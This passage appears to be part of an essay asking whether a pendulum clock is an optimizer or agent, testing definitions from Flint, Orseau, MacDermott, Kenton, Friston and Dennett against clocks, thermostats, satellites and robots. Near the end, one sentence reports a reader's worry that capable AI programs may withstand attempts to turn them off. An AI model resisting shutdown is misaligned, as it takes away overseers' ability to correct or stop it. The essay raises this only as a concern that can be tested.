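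A clock resembles the stone. Saying that it wants its pendulum to swing 3 degrees to either side doesn't tell us that a wide swing takes half an hour to settle. To predict this, the agent description has to include the friction and the impulses, so it contains most of the mechanical description plus a goal. Suppose that both descriptions then predict the ticks equally well, and that the agent description is 15 bits longer. The odds then favor the mechanical description by 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) to 1. More ticks wouldn't change these odds, because both descriptions predict them equally well.

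### A triangle that runs in circles

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each possible device chooses its next move based on its previous move and the type of cell in front of it. Each possible agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The table gives a score for each description, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the description assigns to the triangle's moves. A lower score is better, and a difference of one unit changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

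| What the triangle does | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that runs in circles is the closest to a clock, and the odds are more than 250 million to 1 that it is a device. But all the agents in the comparison had balloons as their goal. The agent description predicted the triangle's moves worse than guessing evenly among the four directions at each of the 25 steps, which would give a negative log-likelihood of 25 ln 4, or 34.7. This is good evidence that the triangle is not trying to reach a balloon, but it leaves open whether the triangle is trying to run in circles. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device,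 although Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls.

Suppose we add a fifth goal, which rewards every step in the right direction around the loop. Orseau and colleagues average over all the rates at which an agent might make mistakes, so an agent that takes the best move at each of 25 steps gets a probability of 1/26. With five equally weighted goals, this becomes 1/130, which has a negative natural logarithm of 4.9. The agent description is now favored by about 500,000 to 1, although the triangle has made the same moves as before.

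The new comparison unfairly favors the agent description, which includes a ready-made goal of circling, while the observer still has to learn the device's rule from the 25 steps. If we also allowed a ready-made rule for circling, the two descriptions would be about equally good, as they are for the thermostat. So we can use Bayes' rule to rank the hypotheses in the comparison, but not to decide whether a loop belongs on the list of possible goals.

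The assumptions about agents also matter. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. If agents may change their goals, the agent description scores 30.3 and the device description 64.5, where lower is better. If each agent must keep to a single goal, the agent description scores 92.1, so the device description is better.

### Treating the escapement's push as a decision

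MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett, but their method produces a score instead of a probability. One first chooses a decision and a target that it might serve. The score is how much better one can predict the decision by assuming it serves the target than by guessing at random. The model of a goal-seeker is as random as possible for a given level of success, and one uses the level that best fits the actual behavior.

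In their example, a mouse can tell whether a piece of cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model does the same. The average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the mouse's choice is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (one bit), the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero.

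We can apply this measure to a clock by treating each impulse as a choice between pushing the pendulum and not pushing it, with the pendulum's energy as the quantity to maximize. The escapement always pushes, which is always the better option, so it scores one bit per push. That equals the score of the best possible mouse, although the mouse has to respond to where the cheese is and the escapement does the same thing every time. If each push counts as a separate decision, a clock that pushes once a second scores 86,400 bits a day.

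If the target is instead a swing of exactly 3 degrees, pushing is right when the swing is narrow or normal, but wrong when it is too wide, because the swing would return to normal sooner without the push. An undisturbed clock still scores one bit per push. If somebody keeps knocking the pendulum so that its swing is too wide half the time, the escapement is right only half the time and scores zero, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Friction still brings the swing back to normal after each knock, but the score covers only the push.

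MacDermott and colleagues discuss this dependence on variables as a limitation. Any system that always responds in the same way gets the top score if the target is its own actions. The score may also change with the number of options listed. If pushing is the only option listed for an escapement, there is no choice to predict and the score is zero. They therefore treat the score as a measure of how much evidence the chosen variables provide. A low score may only mean that someone chose the wrong variables.

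The score also describes only the conditions in which the system operates. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might reveal a system's true goals. If a linkage reversed the effect of the push half the time, the escapement would be right only half the time and would score zero, even when the target is energy.

### Pendulums that seem to infer each other

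The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle mathematically describes systems that keep returning to a limited set of characteristic states. According to *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025), the principle explains why anything that physically exists looks as if it infers the properties of its surroundings.

The description requires a boundary called a Markov blanket, a set of states through which the inside and the outside of a system affect each other. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. For a nervous system, the blanket consists of the sense organs and the muscles.

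Surprisal measures how unlikely an observation is, as minus the logarithm of its probability. Free energy adds a penalty for being wrong about the cause:

F = −ln P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)].

Here o is the observation and s is its hidden cause. Q(s) is the probability distribution over causes that the system implicitly encodes, and P(s|o) is the posterior distribution given the observation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q(s) is from P(s|o). It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal.

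*Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) gives the example of an organism that feels too warm. Suppose it feels this way a quarter of the time, so the surprisal is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. The cause is the sun with probability 0.8 and a fever with probability 0.2, but the organism in effect treats them as equally likely. This adds 0.22, so its free energy is 1.61. The organism can remove the extra 0.22 by revising its beliefs, or it can look for shade and go back to feeling normal, which has a surprisal of only 0.29.

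The same arithmetic applies to a clock. Suppose that small disturbances make the width of its swing vary around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 1% of that width. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the surprisal of a swing that is 10% too wide is 10²/2 = 50 higher than that of a 3-degree swing. With Q = 1000, the swing is still 3.8% too wide after 5.3 minutes, and its excess surprisal has fallen to about 7. The clock behaves as if it expected to swing 3 degrees and acted on this expectation. A marble that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl can be described in the same way, so the description alone can't separate agents from other things that return to their usual state after a disturbance.

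In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) consider two pendulums, like those of Huygens's clocks, that hang from a movable beam. The beam acts as the Markov blanket between them. If someone holds the beam still, the pendulums no longer synchronize. When they are synchronized, each carries information about the other. For example, if synchrony fixes the difference in their phases to within a hundredth of a cycle, the phase of one provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information about the phase of the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude that the pendulums infer each other in a minimal sense, which they call mere active inference.

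Organisms do something more, which Kirchhoff and colleagues call adaptive active inference. An organism has a model of what different actions would lead to and uses it to choose among them. An animal that can't swim, for instance, has to avoid the edge of a river before it falls in. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine pendulums with the same ability, which would jump from beam to beam in search of tiny movements that revealed other pendulums. A real pendulum stays in place and responds only to its beam's current motion.

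Kirchhoff and colleagues add that the ultimate aim of adaptive inference is to become like one of these pendulums, in a world so predictable that nothing is left to decide. Their example is the sea squirt, which eats its own brain once it has attached to a suitable spot. On this account, an agent differs from a clock partly because its world is still uncertain.

It is harder to accept that the clocks infer anything. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat a pendulum's position as its action and its velocity as what it senses, and acknowledge that they are using these words very broadly. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* raises a similar doubt about Friston's simulation of a primordial soup, in which ordinary physical and electrochemical interactions fully account for what he calls inference. Likewise, the forces that pass through the beam are enough to explain why the clocks fall into step.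 *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* (2022) classes synchronized pendulums as natural phenomena and active inference as a tool that scientists made to study such phenomena. If that is right, we can describe a clock as inferring something without concluding that it does.

### How far ahead a system looks

Beni and Friston distinguish kinds of goal-directedness by temporal depth, which is how far a system's model reaches into the past or future. A cup of tea has no temporal depth, since it cools at a rate that depends only on how much warmer it is than the room. They grant the tea a basic kind of goal-directedness because it approaches room temperature, but it has no model of what its cooling will lead to. They put evolution in the same class because natural selection doesn't compare the expected results of alternatives. A person who adds cold milk to the tea has a model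 of what her actions will lead to, so she can weigh the risk of a burnt tongue against what she would learn from a careful sip.

By this standard, a clock falls in the same category as the tea, because its pendulum's energy after one more period depends only on its energy now, just as the tea's next temperature depends only on its present one.

Someone can set an alarm clock tonight to ring tomorrow, but the clock has no model of what would happen if it rang an hour later or not at all, and Beni and Friston require a system to represent such alternatives. Even a calendar clock with a wheel that turns once every four years to allow for leap years has no depth in this sense.

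Beni and Friston's mathematical version of the distinction is less convincing. They call the tea Markovian, meaning that its future depends only on its present state, and the planner non-Markovian, because she takes account of what her future actions might lead to. But her expectations are part of her brain's present state, and if we include them, she is Markovian too. Similarly, a pendulum is non-Markovian if we record only its angle and not its speed, because we then need to know where it has just been to predict where it will go next. The planner differs from the clock in having a model of alternatives, and that difference doesn't depend on which variables we use to describe the two systems.

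### What the observer contributes

Abel and colleagues doubt that any such comparison can be free of arbitrary choices, because one can interpret every system that produces outputs as pursuing some goal. On this reading, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and a rock has the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. Complete indifference fits any behavior, since every action is equally good if nothing matters. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations. They consider the choice of principle arbitrary, but suggest that researchers could compare principles by how well each one predicts or explains.

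An indifferent goal, one that permits every action, is easy to exclude because it predicts none of them. It scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure and loses to any device description that predicts well. Simplicity is harder to apply as a test because the length of a description depends on the language. A language with a short word for "thing that wants to keep swinging" and no word for friction might make the agent description of a clock the shorter one. If it were 5 bits shorter instead of 15 bits longer, the odds would change from 33,000 to 1 against the agent description to 32 to 1 in its favor.

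Orseau and colleagues expect such biases to disappear quickly as evidence comes in. This works when the hypotheses make different predictions, but in the clock example they make the same ones, so observing more ticks can't correct a bias that comes from the language. In one version of their method, the weights take account of computing time. This version counts the time a device spends planning but not the time an agent does, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting each goal at twice its length. A 20-bit goal then counts as 40 bits, which makes it about a million times less likely. They call the resulting probability subjective and accept that it depends on what the observer already knows.

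Dennett (1991) replies to this kind of worry in *Real Patterns*. He shows frames of 900 dots in which each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, except where random noise has changed some of them. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but one can instead state the pattern and list the exceptions. Stating the pattern takes perhaps 50 bits, and identifying one dot out of 900 takes about 10, so a frame with nine exceptions takes about 140 bits.

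For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data points, even if nobody ever finds that description. Which patterns exist therefore doesn't depend on who can notice them. The same data in a different notation might look like noise to us, and creatures with other senses might notice patterns that we miss.

Once we fix a language, the length of the shortest description is an objective fact. Manolo Martínez and a co-author base their criterion for real patterns on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another. Changing the programming language can change this length, but by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

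The ticking of a clock is a real pattern by this standard. If we record whether a clock ticked in each tenth of a second for a day, the record has 864,000 entries, and "a tick at every tenth entry" replaces them all. But the mechanical description and the agent description both capture this pattern. If one takes 200 bits and the other 215, each is more than 99.9% shorter than the record, so the fact that the pattern is real gives us no reason to prefer either description.

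A difference of 15 bits is also small compared with a translation program, which could easily be thousands of bits long. The difference is probably much larger for Flint's builders. A mechanical description that predicts where the bricks will end up after someone removes a wall would have to include what happens in the builders' brains, while an agent description can rely mostly on the blueprint. Only a very strange language would make the mechanical description the shorter one, so the observer's choice of language matters less for builders than for clocks and thermostats.

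More evidence can help to decide between the mechanical and agent descriptions of a clock if it comes from conditions where they disagree. If someone turns the hands back three hours, the hypothesis that the clock wants to show the right time predicts that it will correct itself, and it does not. A defender of the hypothesis could change the goal to swinging exactly as friction and the escapement make it swing. No experiment could count against that goal, because all its predictions come from the mechanical description. But the agent description would then have to contain the whole mechanical description plus the statement that the clock wants to follow it.

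## Boundaries, disturbances and purposes on which the verdict turns

If someone turns a clock's hands back three hours, the clock doesn't correct them, but its owner probably will. So whether the system returns to the right time can depend on whether it includes the owner. Before applying any definition, people have to decide what belongs to the system, which disturbances it should survive, and what they want the definition for. Some of the disagreement about clocks comes from these choices.

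### The clock and the person who winds it

Suppose the owner of an eight-day clock winds it every Sunday. The clock would stop in little more than a week if left alone, but with its owner it may run for decades, since the owner also restarts it after a hard knock. If it loses 10 seconds a day and the owner sets the hands at each winding, it is never more than about 70 seconds wrong. So the clock and owner together tend towards the right time as well as a steady swing.

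The pair of clock and owner also contains an agent, at least by the test of Kenton and colleagues, under which an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. If a repairer reversed the winding mechanism, the owner would soon learn, without any help from the clock, to turn the key the other way.

If the boundary includes the owner, it is hard to say what else it should include. Winding the clock lifts a five-kilogram weight by 1.5 meters, which takes 74 joules. Muscles waste about three quarters of the energy they use, so the owner burns roughly a fiftieth of a gram of sugar per winding. The sugar came from a farm, which depends on the sun. Flint's definition has no rule that excludes the sun, although nobody would include it.

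Abel and colleagues think every such boundary reflects a choice. They repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. They also discuss the condition that an agent must be the source of its own action, and contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. A clock falls between the two. The energy for each push comes from a weight inside the case, but the weight got that energy from the owner's arm up to eight days earlier.

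The boundary may not have to depend on an observer's choice. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) describe a system as autonomous when it regenerates, from within, the constraints that make it what it is. A clock's constraints would include its anchor and gear teeth, which wear down without anything inside the case to renew them, whereas the owner's body renews its own tissues. By this condition, the natural boundary encloses the owner and excludes the clock, which counts as a tool. The theory concerns living things, though, so it may not help much with robots.

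One of Flint's readers mentioned a measure, applicable to any device, of how far a part of the world counts as an individual. It measures how well the part's present state predicts its own future, beyond what the surroundings already predict. For a clock, the result depends on how far ahead one looks. The pendulum's swing and the weight's height predict very well whether the clock will be running in an hour, and knowing about the owner adds almost nothing, but whether it will be running in a month depends mainly on the owner.

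If that is right, there is no single correct boundary, and a verdict on whether a clock is an optimizer is incomplete without a stated boundary and time period. This would be wrong if a measure gave the same boundary over an hour and over a month.

### A satellite with thrusters

Moving the boundary can also turn a disturbance into part of the mechanism. Another reader passed on an example of this in Flint's satellite, noticed by a colleague at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Air resistance and the pressure of sunlight slowly bring a satellite down, so if the target is wreckage on the ground, the satellite is an optimizing system and thrusters that hold it up are a disturbance. If the target is the assigned orbit, the thrusters are part of the system and air resistance is the disturbance.

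Suppose a satellite orbits at an altitude of 400 kilometers, and air resistance lowers it by 2 kilometers a month. The thrusters have to add about 1.1 meters per second of speed each month to compensate. If the satellite carries enough fuel to add 100 meters per second in total, they can do this for a little over seven years, and then the satellite comes down. The fuel is like the clock's raised weight, except that nobody replenishes it.

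Friction in a clock is harder to reclassify. If the target is rest, friction belongs to the mechanism and the escapement disturbs it. If the target is a steady swing, friction disturbs the swing but also brings it back to normal when it is too wide.

The colleague's account of a billiard table shows how treating friction as a disturbance can go wrong. Balls that never slowed down would eventually drop into the pockets, unless they fell into a repeating path. She concluded that a real table also tends towards having every ball in a pocket, although friction usually stops the balls first. By the same reasoning, a clock tends towards knocking its bob against its case, and only friction prevents it. It seems better to follow Flint's rule and analyze the complete physical system, including the air and the rubbing parts.

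### Allowing for a clock that runs down

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint argues that it hardly matters if every optimizing system eventually runs down, since we say that a thermostat keeps a house within a range of temperatures without adding that the universe will one day run down. The argument is less convincing for a clock that stops after eight days, because someone could easily watch it for longer.

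One of Flint's two remedies is to assume an outside supply of power, which means imagining that the clock's weight never reaches the floor. This conflicts with Flint's rule of analyzing complete systems, because it leaves out whatever lifts the weight. This omission matters little if an electric motor lifts the weight, but if the owner does, the analysis leaves out the only agent.

The other remedy, a time limit, can be set anywhere within a wide range. For a clock with a Q of 1000, any limit from about half an hour to eight days will do, a nearly 400-fold range.

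The time limit seems the better remedy because it applies to the whole clock and the assumption is expressed as a number. It also fits the suggestion in *Defining optimization* that optimization may be a temporary property. The laws governing physical systems are often ergodic, meaning roughly that over a very long time a system passes through all the states open to it. Under such laws, a system that has reached a small target set must eventually leave it, whether it is a clock or a builder.

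### Which disturbances count

A pendulum clock recovers from a nudge but not from a bent gear tooth. Tilting can also stop it. If the pendulum must swing 2 degrees to each side to work the anchor and normally swings 3, the clock stops when it is more than 1 degree out of level. If the case leaves the pendulum 8 degrees of room, the bob hits the side on a ship that rolls 10 degrees each way. A spring-driven watch keeps running on the same ship because its balance wheel's rhythm doesn't depend on gravity.

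Someone who calls a clock robust means that it recovers from nudges to the pendulum, and would treat a bent gear tooth as damage rather than as a disturbance. That distinction assumes that the clock ought to be swinging. If the target were rest, holding the pendulum still would help and winding the clock would interfere. Identifying the goal from the disturbances a clock recovers from therefore seems circular, because we need to know the goal to decide which disturbances count.

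Basins of attraction partly solve this problem. The clock's physics determines which states lead back to its loop, so we can find out which disturbances it survives without asking what it is for. But every attractor survives some disturbances. To compare the robustness of two systems, we also have to measure the size of the disturbances, and Ngo objected that we can't do this usefully without already knowing which part does the optimizing.

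The clock supports Ngo, because neither the energy nor the mass involved in a disturbance predicts whether the clock will keep running. It recovers from a push that widens the pendulum's swing from 3 degrees to 7, adding 4.4 times the normal energy, but stops after a touch that removes 0.6 times the normal energy. Moving the hands shifts several grams of metal without affecting the swing, while bending a tooth shifts a few milligrams and stops the clock, because the tooth is part of the escapement. The number of kinds of disturbance is no better a measure, because adding dummy dimensions can raise it without limit.

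We could instead list the disturbances a clock actually meets, by recording everything that happens to it in a hallway for a year, including slammed doors, dusting and curious children. If it meets 200 disturbances and two of them stop it, it survives 99% of them. We can make this record without knowing the clock's goal, so the method avoids circularity. But a metal bar in the same hallway would survive even more, so the method doesn't capture what people mean by pursuing a goal.

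A more demanding test uses an opponent who tries to keep the system from its target. One of Flint's readers recalled that Dennett distinguished random disturbances from adversarial ones and thought a system more agentic if it withstands more types of disturbance. The opponent has to know the target, but we can first use the basins to identify candidate targets and then ask how much work it takes to keep the system away from each one. A finger can stop a clock's pendulum and then hold it still without doing further work. Keeping a metal bar unevenly warm takes a small heater. Keeping Flint's builders from finishing their house requires pulling down walls every night, and after a few nights the builders would probably respond by guarding the house.

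This ranking is closer to common sense than the hallway record, and it uses no goal assumed in advance. If it kept matching people's judgments across a wide range of devices and organisms, the circularity objection would be much weaker. The objection would be strong again if the ranking changed whenever we measured the opponent's effort differently, for instance in energy, time or ingenuity.

### What the definition is for

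Kosoy questions the usefulness of Flint's definition because it groups AI with pandemics, global warming and vacuum bubbles. A vacuum bubble is a hypothetical region where space has dropped to a lower-energy state, and it would expand at nearly the speed of light. Kosoy mentions the fear that a particle accelerator might create one. Vaccines help against infections and cutting emissions helps against warming, but the only defense against a vacuum bubble is not to create it. These three risks have little in common that would help someone working on AI.

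Flint wants a class wider than agents because some systems that aren't agents may also reshape the world. He places optimizing systems between goal-directed agents and the larger class of AI services. The term "AI services" comes from Eric Drexler, who pointed out that the most economically important AI systems are not agents. A network that identifies faces is an AI service but not an optimizing system, and a robot with the goal of moving a ball is an agent. Flint's example of an optimizing system that isn't an agent is a tree.

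Kosoy replied that a tree is not an AI system, and asked for an example that is. Kosoy agreed that AI systems can be dangerous even if nobody designed them as agents, but thought this was because agency can arise without design. The colleague at Johns Hopkins pointed out a related problem, which is that nearly every control system meets Flint's definition, so if all optimizing systems are AI systems, a thermostat is one. A clock would be one too, which is even harder to accept. Flint's ordering works only if we restrict it to AI from the start.

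A dangerous AI system that reliably steers towards a target but isn't an agent would answer Kosoy. A trained program that no longer changes might be an example, since Kenton and colleagues generally don't count such programs as agents. Kosoy could respond that a program with fixed code may still learn about its surroundings while it runs. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as learning before they could agree on the example.

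The wide class could also be justified if one method worked for everything in it, even though the remedies differ. For example, ecologists and climate scientists look for slower recovery from disturbances as a sign that a system is close to a sudden change. This works for the van der Pol oscillator, which recovers more slowly as μ falls towards zero and doesn't recover at all when μ reaches zero. It fails for a pendulum clock, because dirt that lowers Q from 1000 to 440 shortens the recovery time from 5.3 minutes to 2.3, and a little more dirt stops the clock. An owner might notice the swing getting narrower, but would have to know how clocks work to read that as a warning. This is only one method, but its failure on so simple a device favors Kosoy.

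A definition's purpose can also determine which disturbances count. One reader of Flint's essay argued that as AI programs become able to do more tasks in more conditions, the disturbances they withstand may include our attempts to turn them off. Someone with this worry can test whether a program withstands those attempts without settling what its goal is. A clock doesn't raise this worry, because anyone can open the case and stop it.

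Including too much in a definition of optimization is a more serious mistake when the definition is used to decide moral responsibility. Kagan and colleagues warn that if we judge agency by outward behavior, we may assign responsibility or moral standing to things that merely behave like agents. A definition that includes clocks would be a poor guide to assigning blame, even if it suits an engineer.

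Bedau rejects the view that a system has a goal only relative to human interest in it. That view implies that there would be no goals without humans, and that undiscovered organisms have no goals, when in fact they do. Bedau adds that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl doesn't give the marble a goal. These are good objections to saying that a clock has a goal because we find it interesting. They don't apply to choosing a definition to suit a purpose, because our interests then decide only what we ask about the clock, not whether it recovers or learns.

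### Seven devices compared

The table applies six criteria to seven devices. Flint's criterion is that a device returns after a push. The criterion that it settles in one state is a version of the view that a repeating motion has no goal. Heylighen requires a flow of energy, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow require the correction of a measured error. The last two columns use the tests of Kenton and colleagues and of Orseau and colleagues. Many entries extend these criteria to devices that these researchers don't discuss.

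| Device | Returns after a push | Settles in one state | Needs a flow of energy | Corrects a measured error | Adapts if its actions have new effects | Better described as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Frictionless pendulum | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Escapement clock | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
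| Thermostat, heater and room | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | About even |
| Signal-corrected clock | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | About even |
| Vase-moving robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it can relearn | Yes |

Bedau's requirement that something must benefit is left out because it wouldn't distinguish between these devices. None has interests of its own, so each could meet the requirement only if somebody used it.

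The criteria agree about the frictionless pendulum, which fails all of them, and nearly agree about the robot. They disagree most about the systems in between. Requiring a system to settle in one state gives the strangest grouping, because the marble, the flame and the robot pass and the thermostat fails. An ordinary on/off thermostat might start the heater at 19.5 degrees and stop it at 20.5, so the room's temperature keeps rising and falling. This makes the room and its heater a self-sustained oscillator, much like a clock.

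The escapement clock and the signal-corrected clock differ in two columns, both because the corrected clock has an added device that compares its time with a signal. People who see a goal in the corrected clock but not in the escapement clock are therefore probably responding to the measured error. One could test this by showing them a corrected clock whose signal had failed and asking whether it still had the goal.

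The table's entries also depend on where we draw the system's boundary. If we include the owner who winds the escapement clock and sets its hands, the clock's last three entries all become yes, although nothing inside the case has changed.
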